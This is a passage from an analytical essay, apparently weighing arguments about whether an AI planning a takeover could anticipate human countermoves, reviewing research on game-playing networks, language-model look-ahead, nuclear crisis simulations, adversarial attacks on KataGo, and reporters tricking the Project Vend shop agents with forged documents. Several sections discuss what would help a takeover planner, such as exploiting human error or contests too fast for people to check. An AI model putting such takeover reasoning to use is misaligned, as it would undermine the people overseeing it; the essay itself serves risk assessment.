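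A probe might find information that the network never uses. To check, the researchers built levels where the network normally takes a short route over a longer one. They then added numbers to its activations that, according to the probes, represented never stepping on the short route and heading towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials. With random numbers of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent. Redirecting a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of trials, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random numbers.

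When the researchers made the network stand still for five turns before starting, its internal plan moved closer to what it eventually did. They also give examples of it planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, the closest Sokoban comes to a surprise countermove.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined a similar network. They could predict which way its boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. This is much further than anyone has found in chess, probably because Sokoban has no opponent. The network sometimes walked in circles before making a push that it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it circled. The researchers found no sign that it compares several plans and picks the best, which they would require before calling the process search, though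 they have low confidence in this conclusion.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network builds a plan. The network stores the route in 59 of its internal channels. Wiping these channels' memory cut its success rate by 58 per cent. Wiping a random 37 of them cut it by 41 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for 37 channels that don't hold the route. Connections between the channels extend the route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If the route runs into an obstacle, the same connections erase its last few steps and another route can take its place. The connections encode how each move changes the position, so the network had learnt part of a world model.

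A defender of step 5 could reply that these networks do simulate, but internally. The Sokoban results partly support this, but they also create a problem for step 6. The network has no separate component for a world model, yet part of one formed inside it because it helped to solve levels. Nobody could have ruled this out from the design. If the networks instead anticipate without simulating, step 5 is false. Either way, a system that shows no explicit simulation may still be anticipating, and the only way to find out is to test its behaviour or look inside it. Jenner and colleagues caution that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

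### Predicting a person's reply

Leela's networks are trained to find the best continuation, but people often play something else. Maia, a family of networks from 2020, predicts the move that a person of a given rating will make. It learnt by imitating 12 million human games and doesn't search. It gets the exact move right about half the time, from about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Search would probably add little accuracy, judging by Jacob and colleagues' experiment with a similar chess network. A later program called Allie also predicts the moves of players at a given level.

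Someone could use such a predictor to set traps by choosing moves that a player of a certain strength tends to answer badly. But a program that is right half the time will predict four replies in a row only about 6 per cent of the time if its errors are independent, so a plan that relied on the most likely reply at each turn would usually fail. The predictor also gives probabilities for the other moves, which a careful planner would take into account.

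### What the training supplied

DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games in training. Ataraxos played 163 million, which would take one person more than 9,000 years of nonstop play at half an hour a game. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the network, and AlphaStar's league added programs trained to find its mistakes. A finished network may therefore seem to foresee a countermove because it lost to that countermove many times in training. As with the poker programs, this works only because the practice games have the same rules as the real ones.

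Even a change in board size can cause trouble. The Sokoban network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it solved a 40-by-40 level only after Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened, by a factor of 1.4, the connections that extend its routes. The planning method carried over to the larger board, but the network couldn't apply it without this adjustment.

Language models can learn from search in a similar way. Bhaskar and colleagues joined one of Leela's networks to a small language model and trained the combination to explain its moves. They repeatedly had it analyse the positions after its most promising moves, then trained it on a summary of those analyses. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. The method depends on the rules of chess, which determine the position each move leads to. A planner dealing with people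 would first need a way to predict what they would do next.

Most of the programs that played people also used a fixed policy, so they would not change if an opponent studied them. Niemeijer won only one game in 20 against Ataraxos, but people have beaten other strong networks after finding a flaw in how they play.

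## How well do language models anticipate countermoves?

Step 6 of the argument is that language models lack a world model. If the networks in the last section looked ahead, they did so inside their activations. Many language models can also look ahead in writing, because developers now train them as reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. These notes can work through moves and replies, such as "if I ask for Friday she will say she is away, so I should offer Thursday". A reasoning model can therefore simulate explicitly, as step 5 requires, without a separate search program. It might still predict the replies badly, or predict them well and then ignore its predictions.

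### Turning working notes into search trees

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for both faults in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is much rarer online than chess, so language models are less likely to have memorised good play. Psychologists had also already worked out how people plan in it.

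The researchers held a tournament among 27 language models in which every pair played four games. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other companies show outsiders only a summary of their models' notes. The analysis of planning therefore covers 9,696 turns from 14 models whose full notes were available, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3.

GPT-5 converted the notes for each turn into a search tree of the moves the model considered, the replies it expected to each, its answers to those replies and so on. To check the conversion, a person did the same by hand for 140 sets of notes. The two agreed on the length of the longest line in 98.6 per cent of cases and on the entire tree in 75 per cent. When they differed, it was typically by a single move.

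Models with bigger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, run at two levels of effort, built bigger trees and won more often at the higher level. This is good evidence that the extra deliberation helped, since nothing else about the model had changed.

The trees were shallow, however. The longest line in a tree averaged 1.78 ply across the models, with individual models averaging between 1.00 and 3.48. A line of one ply contains no reply, so on many turns the models wrote down no countermove. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 ply ahead in this game, with stronger players looking further. The comparison is rough because researchers inferred the human figure from people's moves, while Chen and colleagues took the model figure from the models' notes.

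Looking further ahead didn't detectably help the models either, once the researchers controlled for how many first moves each model considered. Models that considered more first moves won more often.

### Does the look-ahead decide the move?

To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues tried several formulas that predict a move from a tree. All of them give each position s a score h(s), which counts each player's lines of two, three and four pieces that the other player hasn't blocked, and adds something for pieces near the centre. The formulas differ in what they do with the deeper parts of the tree. The most general one gives a position the value

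V(s) = h(s) if the notes go no further,

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′) if the language model moves next,

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′) if the opponent moves next.

Here s′ stands for the positions after s that appear in the notes. The third line takes the minimum because the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the model. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the look-ahead counts. If γ is 1, only the final position in each line of play matters, as in an ordinary chess program. If γ is 0, the player judges each move only by the position immediately after it, which the researchers call myopic.

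For example, suppose the position after move A scores 5, and the notes list two replies that lead to scores of 2 and −4. The position after move B scores 3, and the replies to it lead to scores of 1 and 2.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | B |
| 1 | −4 | 1 | B |

A player who writes down the damaging reply to A and plays A anyway is behaving as though γ were close to 0. The language models played this way, with a best-fitting γ near zero for every model. The myopic formula also predicted each model's moves better than the formula that used the whole tree. On turns where only one of the two formulas predicted the move correctly, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the whole-tree formula 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite for human players.

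The more successful language models gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own. The myopic formula scores the board just after the model's move, when the opponent is about to play, so an opponent's unblocked line of three can win on the next turn. A player who recognizes this danger will block the line without imagining the opponent's reply, which is a form of implicit anticipation that works one move ahead.

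The researchers then tested whether the notes cause the move. They deleted parts of three language models' notes, had each model choose a move again using the remaining notes, and counted how often its move changed.

| Paragraphs deleted | Moves changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, except analysis of the chosen move's immediate effect | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
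| The same, except all analysis of the chosen move at any depth | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

The notes clearly matter, since deleting the case for a move often made the model choose a different one. But once the shallow analysis was there, putting back the deeper analysis hardly changed anything. This test could understate the effect of deeper analysis, because a shallow paragraph might contain a verdict the model reached after looking deeper. However, the formulas also suggest that deeper analysis has little effect, and they don't depend on deleting anything.

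Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. Language models may be bad at carrying the values of later positions back to earlier ones through a long text, or they may have learnt to look for obvious threats instead. They may also be right to distrust their own forecasts of distant positions, since models that misread their own poker hands may well lose track of a board four moves ahead.

These results count against step 6 as it stands, because a model that writes down a legal reply and what follows from it has some ability to predict the results of an action. The sceptics' doubts are still reasonable, since the prediction seldom affected what the model did. But the results come from one small game and from models of 2025. The notes may also be incomplete, because a chess network can look ahead without writing anything, and a language model may do so too.

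### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied anticipation in simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. Every turn had three stages:

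1. The model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match.

The model chose from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 to 1000, which the players never saw. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately.

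The table gives each model's average forecasting error on that scale and its results against the other two models. A positive bias means opponents were more aggressive than the model had forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
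| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Overall, Claude won eight games, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four, the same order as their forecasting accuracy. Payne takes this as one sign that the models' reasoning affects their decisions. But with only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. Claude, the best forecaster, won the smallest share of the games with a deadline. The paper's appendix presents the forecasting errors as covering the whole tournament, but its main text attributes the same figures to the games without a deadline, so it isn't clear whether Claude's forecasts got worse as deadlines approached.

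An error of 85 points is also larger than it looks on a scale that goes up to 1000, because the models' average actions were mostly below 200. A forecaster who always predicted moderate hostility would often have been fairly close.

The worst forecasts came when a rival changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents learnt that they could pressure it. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end if it was losing. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still forecast a milder move.

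These forecasts extrapolated from the opponent's record to a situation where it no longer applied, which is the failure expected from steps 3 and 4 of the argument. An opponent's record can also be misleading. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see a history of its earlier turns, but Payne found that they didn't adapt.

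GPT-5.2 also failed to act on its own predictions. In the games without a deadline, it predicted that Claude would probably treat restraint as weakness, but stayed restrained. The language models in the poker study also described sensible plans that they did not follow. Payne suspects that training with human raters, who reward mild answers, made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate. If so, its passivity is weak evidence about whether it could foresee the consequences.

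### What the design of the games may explain

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without, so the deadline may not have caused the change in GPT-5.2. Because the rules gave territory to whichever side was more aggressive, a reckless player could win with poor forecasts if its opponents backed down too often.

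*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, focuses on a rule that gave the game a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a player's nuclear action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and no opponent could have foreseen them, so some apparent forecasting errors may have been bad luck.

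In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own crisis game, in which the players wrote their moves freely and set their own aims. The two sides avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the border dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered, but they suspect that the goals in a game drive escalation more than the models' dispositions do.

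Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Language models learn from texts in which nuclear strategists discuss threats and resolve far more than backing down, and in which governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They also argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models and very little about how people would behave.

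The forecasts are limited evidence of how well models would anticipate people, because each model was predicting another language model that had learnt from much the same texts. A model that assumed its opponent reasoned as it did might predict well in such a game but badly against a frightened president. Payne found an example of this assumption even among the models. GPT-5.2 preferred to do what it had announced, and when Claude didn't do the same, GPT-5.2 blamed poor self-control and didn't consider that Claude might be doing it deliberately.

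League and Dawson also report behaviour close to what the sceptics fear. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A planner that repeats history this way would stick to a precedented opening even after its opponents had made it pointless. The researchers call their testing limited, and propose a larger study that would move historical scenarios away from the record a little at a time, to find where a model stops repeating it.

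### Predicting people

In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model built to predict human choices. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than almost all the models that psychologists had built for particular experiments.

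Critics doubt that Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, has learnt how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose option A, and Centaur often kept giving the answer that suited the original question, though a person would have noticed the change. A planner that relied on such a model might predict people accurately in familiar situations but fail to notice when they began to follow different rules.

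Language models can also predict how groups will respond on average. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Many of the experiments tested persuasive messages. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the model did as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended.

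Individuals are much harder to predict. In a 2025 study of "digital twins", Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a language model a long record of one person's answers and asked it to answer new questions as that person. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged about 0.2, which means the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

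The difference between predicting average responses and predicting individuals matters because opposition to a takeover might depend on very few people. A planner spreading a message to millions could rely on averages. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, where a handful of insiders decide whether to shut a system down, the planner would need to predict what those particular people would do in a situation that no survey has covered.

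### Crisis games with people in them

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of students in American business and policy courses. The students had played four simulated crises, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. In three of the simulations, the groups chose again after seeing what everyone had done. The language models received the same briefings and lists.

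| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each list had three to six actions, so choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The models did about that well in the second round. The students were reacting to one another in that round, so a sceptic would expect the drop. But part of the drop occurred because the wildfire simulation, which produced the closest agreement, had only one round and so isn't included in the second column.

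A different choice isn't necessarily a worse one, and the students weren't seasoned diplomats. The models were also choosing their own actions rather than predicting the students'. Their explanations are more informative than their choices. All six mostly justified their actions by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and Solopova and colleagues found little reasoning about adversaries. Payne's models, which had to assess and forecast an opponent every turn, reasoned about adversaries constantly. This fits Maloo's view that a model can simulate its opponents when prompted, but may not notice on its own that the situation calls for it.

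In another experiment, teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated such teams. Payne reports that the models were considerably more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

In these two comparisons, people and models played separately. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which they played against each other, held by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia in a crisis that began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The game had five turns and covered about a day.

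The model kept up steady pressure without starting a war, and some of its moves divided the allies. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard ships, a complaint to the United Nations, a ban on some oil exports and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some of the officers then wanted to press on, while others urged restraint. A planner facing united opposition would need to create this kind of division, and the model did so despite being old and having only a few pages of instructions.

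The officers and outside experts on Russia were less impressed by how the model adapted. Participants thought its pressure sometimes seemed decided in advance rather than a response to what NATO had done. The model also proposed a United Nations conference on the Arctic environment with no purpose anyone could identify. The experts found the model too measured for the Kremlin, which they said sometimes holds back and sometimes reacts out of all proportion.

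Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and let NATO's actions change the model's priorities only slightly. No human team played Russia for comparison, and nobody judged who won, so the game shows only that a language model can create difficult choices for experienced people, not whether it anticipated those choices.

### Which findings newer models may have overtaken

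Wolfe's result is the most likely to be out of date, since it comes from the oldest model. Language models improved enormously on the poker benchmark between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions is also from 2026, and debaters do respond to each other's arguments. But a debate rewards good answers to what the other person has just said, which may take little foresight.

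Newer models may also build bigger trees than the shallow ones in the four-in-a-row study, because more effort produced bigger trees in that study and developers have kept increasing the effort their models can use. It is less clear whether newer models act on what they foresee. Chen and colleagues think that longer notes alone won't make models do this, and that developers may have to reward models specifically for using their look-ahead. Training that rewards only the final result could also work, in tasks where ignoring a countermove makes that result much worse.

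The researchers have published their code and game records, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model whose full notes are public. For some models, including some of the strongest, developers publish only summaries of the notes, so only the developers could run the test.

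## What happens when people study the system and adapt?

The professionals who played Libratus studied it for 20 days, but the program repaired its gaps each night. Most other strong programs don't change while people study them, and a few have faced opponents with the time and motive to look for weaknesses. The cases below give some idea of what people can achieve by adapting to a system that normally beats them.

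### A blind spot in a Go program

KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professionals' moves, chooses moves with a neural network and a search. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree of continuations. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They gave themselves the same access as anyone who can run a copy of KataGo, so they could give its network any position and see which moves it favoured, but they couldn't see the numbers inside the network. The copy was frozen, so it didn't learn from its defeats.

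The adversary began with random settings and learnt by playing against the frozen copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program's search assumes the opponent will choose moves as the program would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, which gave the adversary a far better model of its opponent than anyone has of a person.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass, by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

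Researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo lost 97 per cent of its games. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

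The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges. This bears on step 5, because KataGo explicitly simulated millions of replies and still lost, since the network that evaluated the simulated positions was wrong about rings. A planner with a mistaken idea of how people behave could likewise simulate many replies and choose badly.

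One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, then learnt the method from records of the adversary's games and used it without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the research. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any person or program. Other people have since used the method against several other Go programs.

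Finding the weakness took much more work than using it. Training the second adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Once it was known, a skilled Go player needed only some game records to use it.

Pelrine's knowledge also carried over to other programs better than the adversary's did. The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because its search still predicted the replies that KataGo would make. Pelrine understood the idea behind the ring, which Chassy and Gobet would call multi-use knowledge, and he beat Leela Zero even when it made 100,000 visits a move.

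### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By the following May, the original adversary hardly ever won. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the repaired versions, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and then tried two defences of their own. In the first, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In the second, they built a Go program around a different type of network, to see whether the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. Ring attacks beat that program too. The table gives results for KataGo. Each version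 faced an adversary trained or retrained against it or a closely related version.

| KataGo's defence | Visits a move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
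| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences were partly successful. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary nearly all the time, provided it did some search, and it was harder for the new adversaries to beat when it searched deeply. But the adversary that won 81 per cent was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and its training had not included the versions from the intermediate rounds.

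Most of the new attacks were rings again, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside. People find all the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. One adversary used a different kind of attack, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, although more search weakened the attack considerably. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates poorly.

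KataGo had every advantage the poker programs had, including fixed rules and unlimited practice. It was still vulnerable to opponents who looked for its mistakes, and after each repair they could find a slightly different one. This strongly supports the view that people can defeat a much more capable system if they can study it for long enough.

### Dota and StarCraft players

OpenAI had a similar worry about its Dota programs. In 2017 it invited players to beat an early one-against-one version by any means they liked, and they played more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three kinds of successful trick. In one, the player lured computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him until dozens were following. The bot played badly in situations very different from those it had trained on. A professional also beat it by buying a healing item unusually early and then drawing it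 into a fight it predicted it would win.

A 2018 version of OpenAI Five won two games against a strong human team, then lost the third after the audience deliberately chose awkward characters for it (OpenAI, 2018). By April 2019 the program could beat the world champions, but OpenAI still didn't know how far players could exploit it with clever strategies. It opened the program to the public for four days partly to find out.

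Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 42 human wins. According to GamesBeat, it took 459 games to get the first. One team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, so these four teams had at least 19 of the 42 wins. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team used split-pushing throughout, a strategy in which players spread out and attack several parts of the map at once.

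Those ten wins were very unlikely to be luck. Teams that won at least once had an overall win rate of 24 per cent, and at that rate a run of ten wins would occur about six times in ten million tries. The team had evidently found a weakness it could use repeatedly. Hardly any of the others who played the same program that weekend found one.

Grzegorz Komincz, a StarCraft II professional known as MaNa, lost 5–0 to DeepMind's AlphaStar before beating it in a live game in January 2019. DeepMind had used a different version in each of the first five games, so what he learnt about one was of limited use against the next. In the live game, he repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar marched its army home to deal with them, he withdrew, and the army set off again. This gave him time to build a stronger force and win. It was only one game, against a new version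 that had to move its view around the map as people do, which earlier versions hadn't needed to.

### Starting a piece down

In odds chess, one side starts without one of its pieces. That side needs its opponent to make mistakes, as does a planner attempting a takeover from a weak position.

Ordinary chess programs are poor at setting traps for people. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains that they play worse when giving large odds once their search goes beyond a certain depth. The search assumes that the opponent replies as well as the program would. A deep search therefore finds the one reply that defeats a trap, and the program abandons the trap, even though a person would probably have fallen into it.

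Joshi changed the search so that its simulated opponent stays fallible. Once the search has examined the opponent's possible replies a set number of times, it freezes the probability it assigns to each one. Further search improves the program's own plans, but the simulated opponent still makes the mistakes of a hasty player. The table shows how often each method won against the same opponent when the program started without its queen.

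| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero use this method in bots that anyone can play online. They also trained special networks, because ordinary ones played worse the more pieces were missing and seemed to treat absent bishops as still on the board, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who isn't certain, says the special networks trained against the Maia networks, which imitate human players. The bots would then have a model of people in general, though they don't adjust to the individual player.

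The results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also collects results against grandmasters, and from forum posts. The posts are by Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and by Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

| Piece missing | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
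|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly the same | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of about 2170 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Several hours a game | Behind 3–4 with one game left |

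People do much better against the bots when they have more time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its rook-odds bot performs about 600 rating points worse in slow games than in fast ones. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes an earlier knight-odds match against the grandmaster Awonder Liang, who lost six and drew four of the ten fastest games but won one and drew three of the other four. Even in slow games, people have to play very accurately to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90 per cent.

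In a takeover, this implies that a planner in a weak position could gain a lot from a good general model of human error, and that it would do best in a contest that moved too fast for people to check their decisions. Chess exaggerates the danger because players can't bring in new pieces or ask the other side to stop the game.

### Does practice help?

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games against a bot that gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14. He was losing after his first day, and said his many earlier games against the queen-odds bots had helped. The runner-up, an international master, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came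 close.

*How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes almost 1,000 games that a much weaker player played against the knight-odds bot, scoring about 1 per cent. He noticed that Leela sometimes repeated an opening that could lead to an endgame where it kept following the same plan. He started resigning nearly every game that went another way, so his score understates how well he played. He gradually improved his moves in that endgame until he won.

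His explanation is that the bot picks moves that work well against imperfect players, even when a sounder defence is available. This is the usual risk of exploitative play, and here the habits that beat most people gave a patient opponent a weakness to target. He learnt to beat the bot in one endgame, but not in general.

The bots were improving at the same time. Joshi's search alone added about 150 rating points in online games against people. By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games, which gave people many chances to study them, but the strongest bots still beat most masters in fast games.

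### Talking a shopkeeper round

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from a partner, Andon Labs. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Customers dealt with it over the staff's messaging system and could argue with it. In the first phase, employees who enjoyed teasing it persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

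Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer Claude models ran the shop. They could see what each item had cost and had to follow a price-checking procedure before making an offer. A second AI agent acted as chief executive and set targets. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. However, the chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing blind spots because they ran on the same model.

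The improvement was greatest with honest customers. Others grew tired of pressing for discounts and tried other things. One employee nearly got a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, but a colleague pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Another claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted in a contest to choose a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job of chief executive.

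When the staff's interest faded, Anthropic invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try. One made up a newsroom rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero, as FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) recounts. With the chief executive in charge, Claudius began refusing such requests. A reporter then produced forged documents. One stated that the business existed partly to provide fun for the newspaper's employees. Another recorded a board meeting that had suspended the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. According to To Vima, which carried the newspaper's article, Claudius and the chief executive, also an AI agent, discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

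The chief executive was there to prevent the first kind of trick, so the reporter attacked the chief executive's authority. This is the sort of countermove that step 3 describes, and neither agent anticipated it. The episode also fits Maloo's complaint that language models don't notice when a person is probing them for weaknesses.

However, the failure may have had causes other than poor foresight. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the newsroom agent had accumulated more text than it could consider at once. A system more strongly driven to make money might have examined the documents more carefully. The models date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

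### Defenders who respond to an intrusion

Developers test AI systems against human defences most thoroughly in computer security, but these tests often include no human defenders. In the usual capture-the-flag contest, entrants look for a hidden piece of text in deliberately insecure software, which stays the same between attempts. Many test ranges, which simulate an organisation's whole network, are also static because nobody is on duty to notice an intruder and lock the accounts it is using.

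As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt to break into a network has a 10 per cent chance of success. If nobody is watching, an intruder that tries up to 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting in. If a defender has a 30 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt and then disconnects the network, the intruder's chance is at most about 27 per cent, however many attempts it makes. The intruder is equally skilled in both cases, so a high score on an unguarded test network is a poor guide to success against people who respond.

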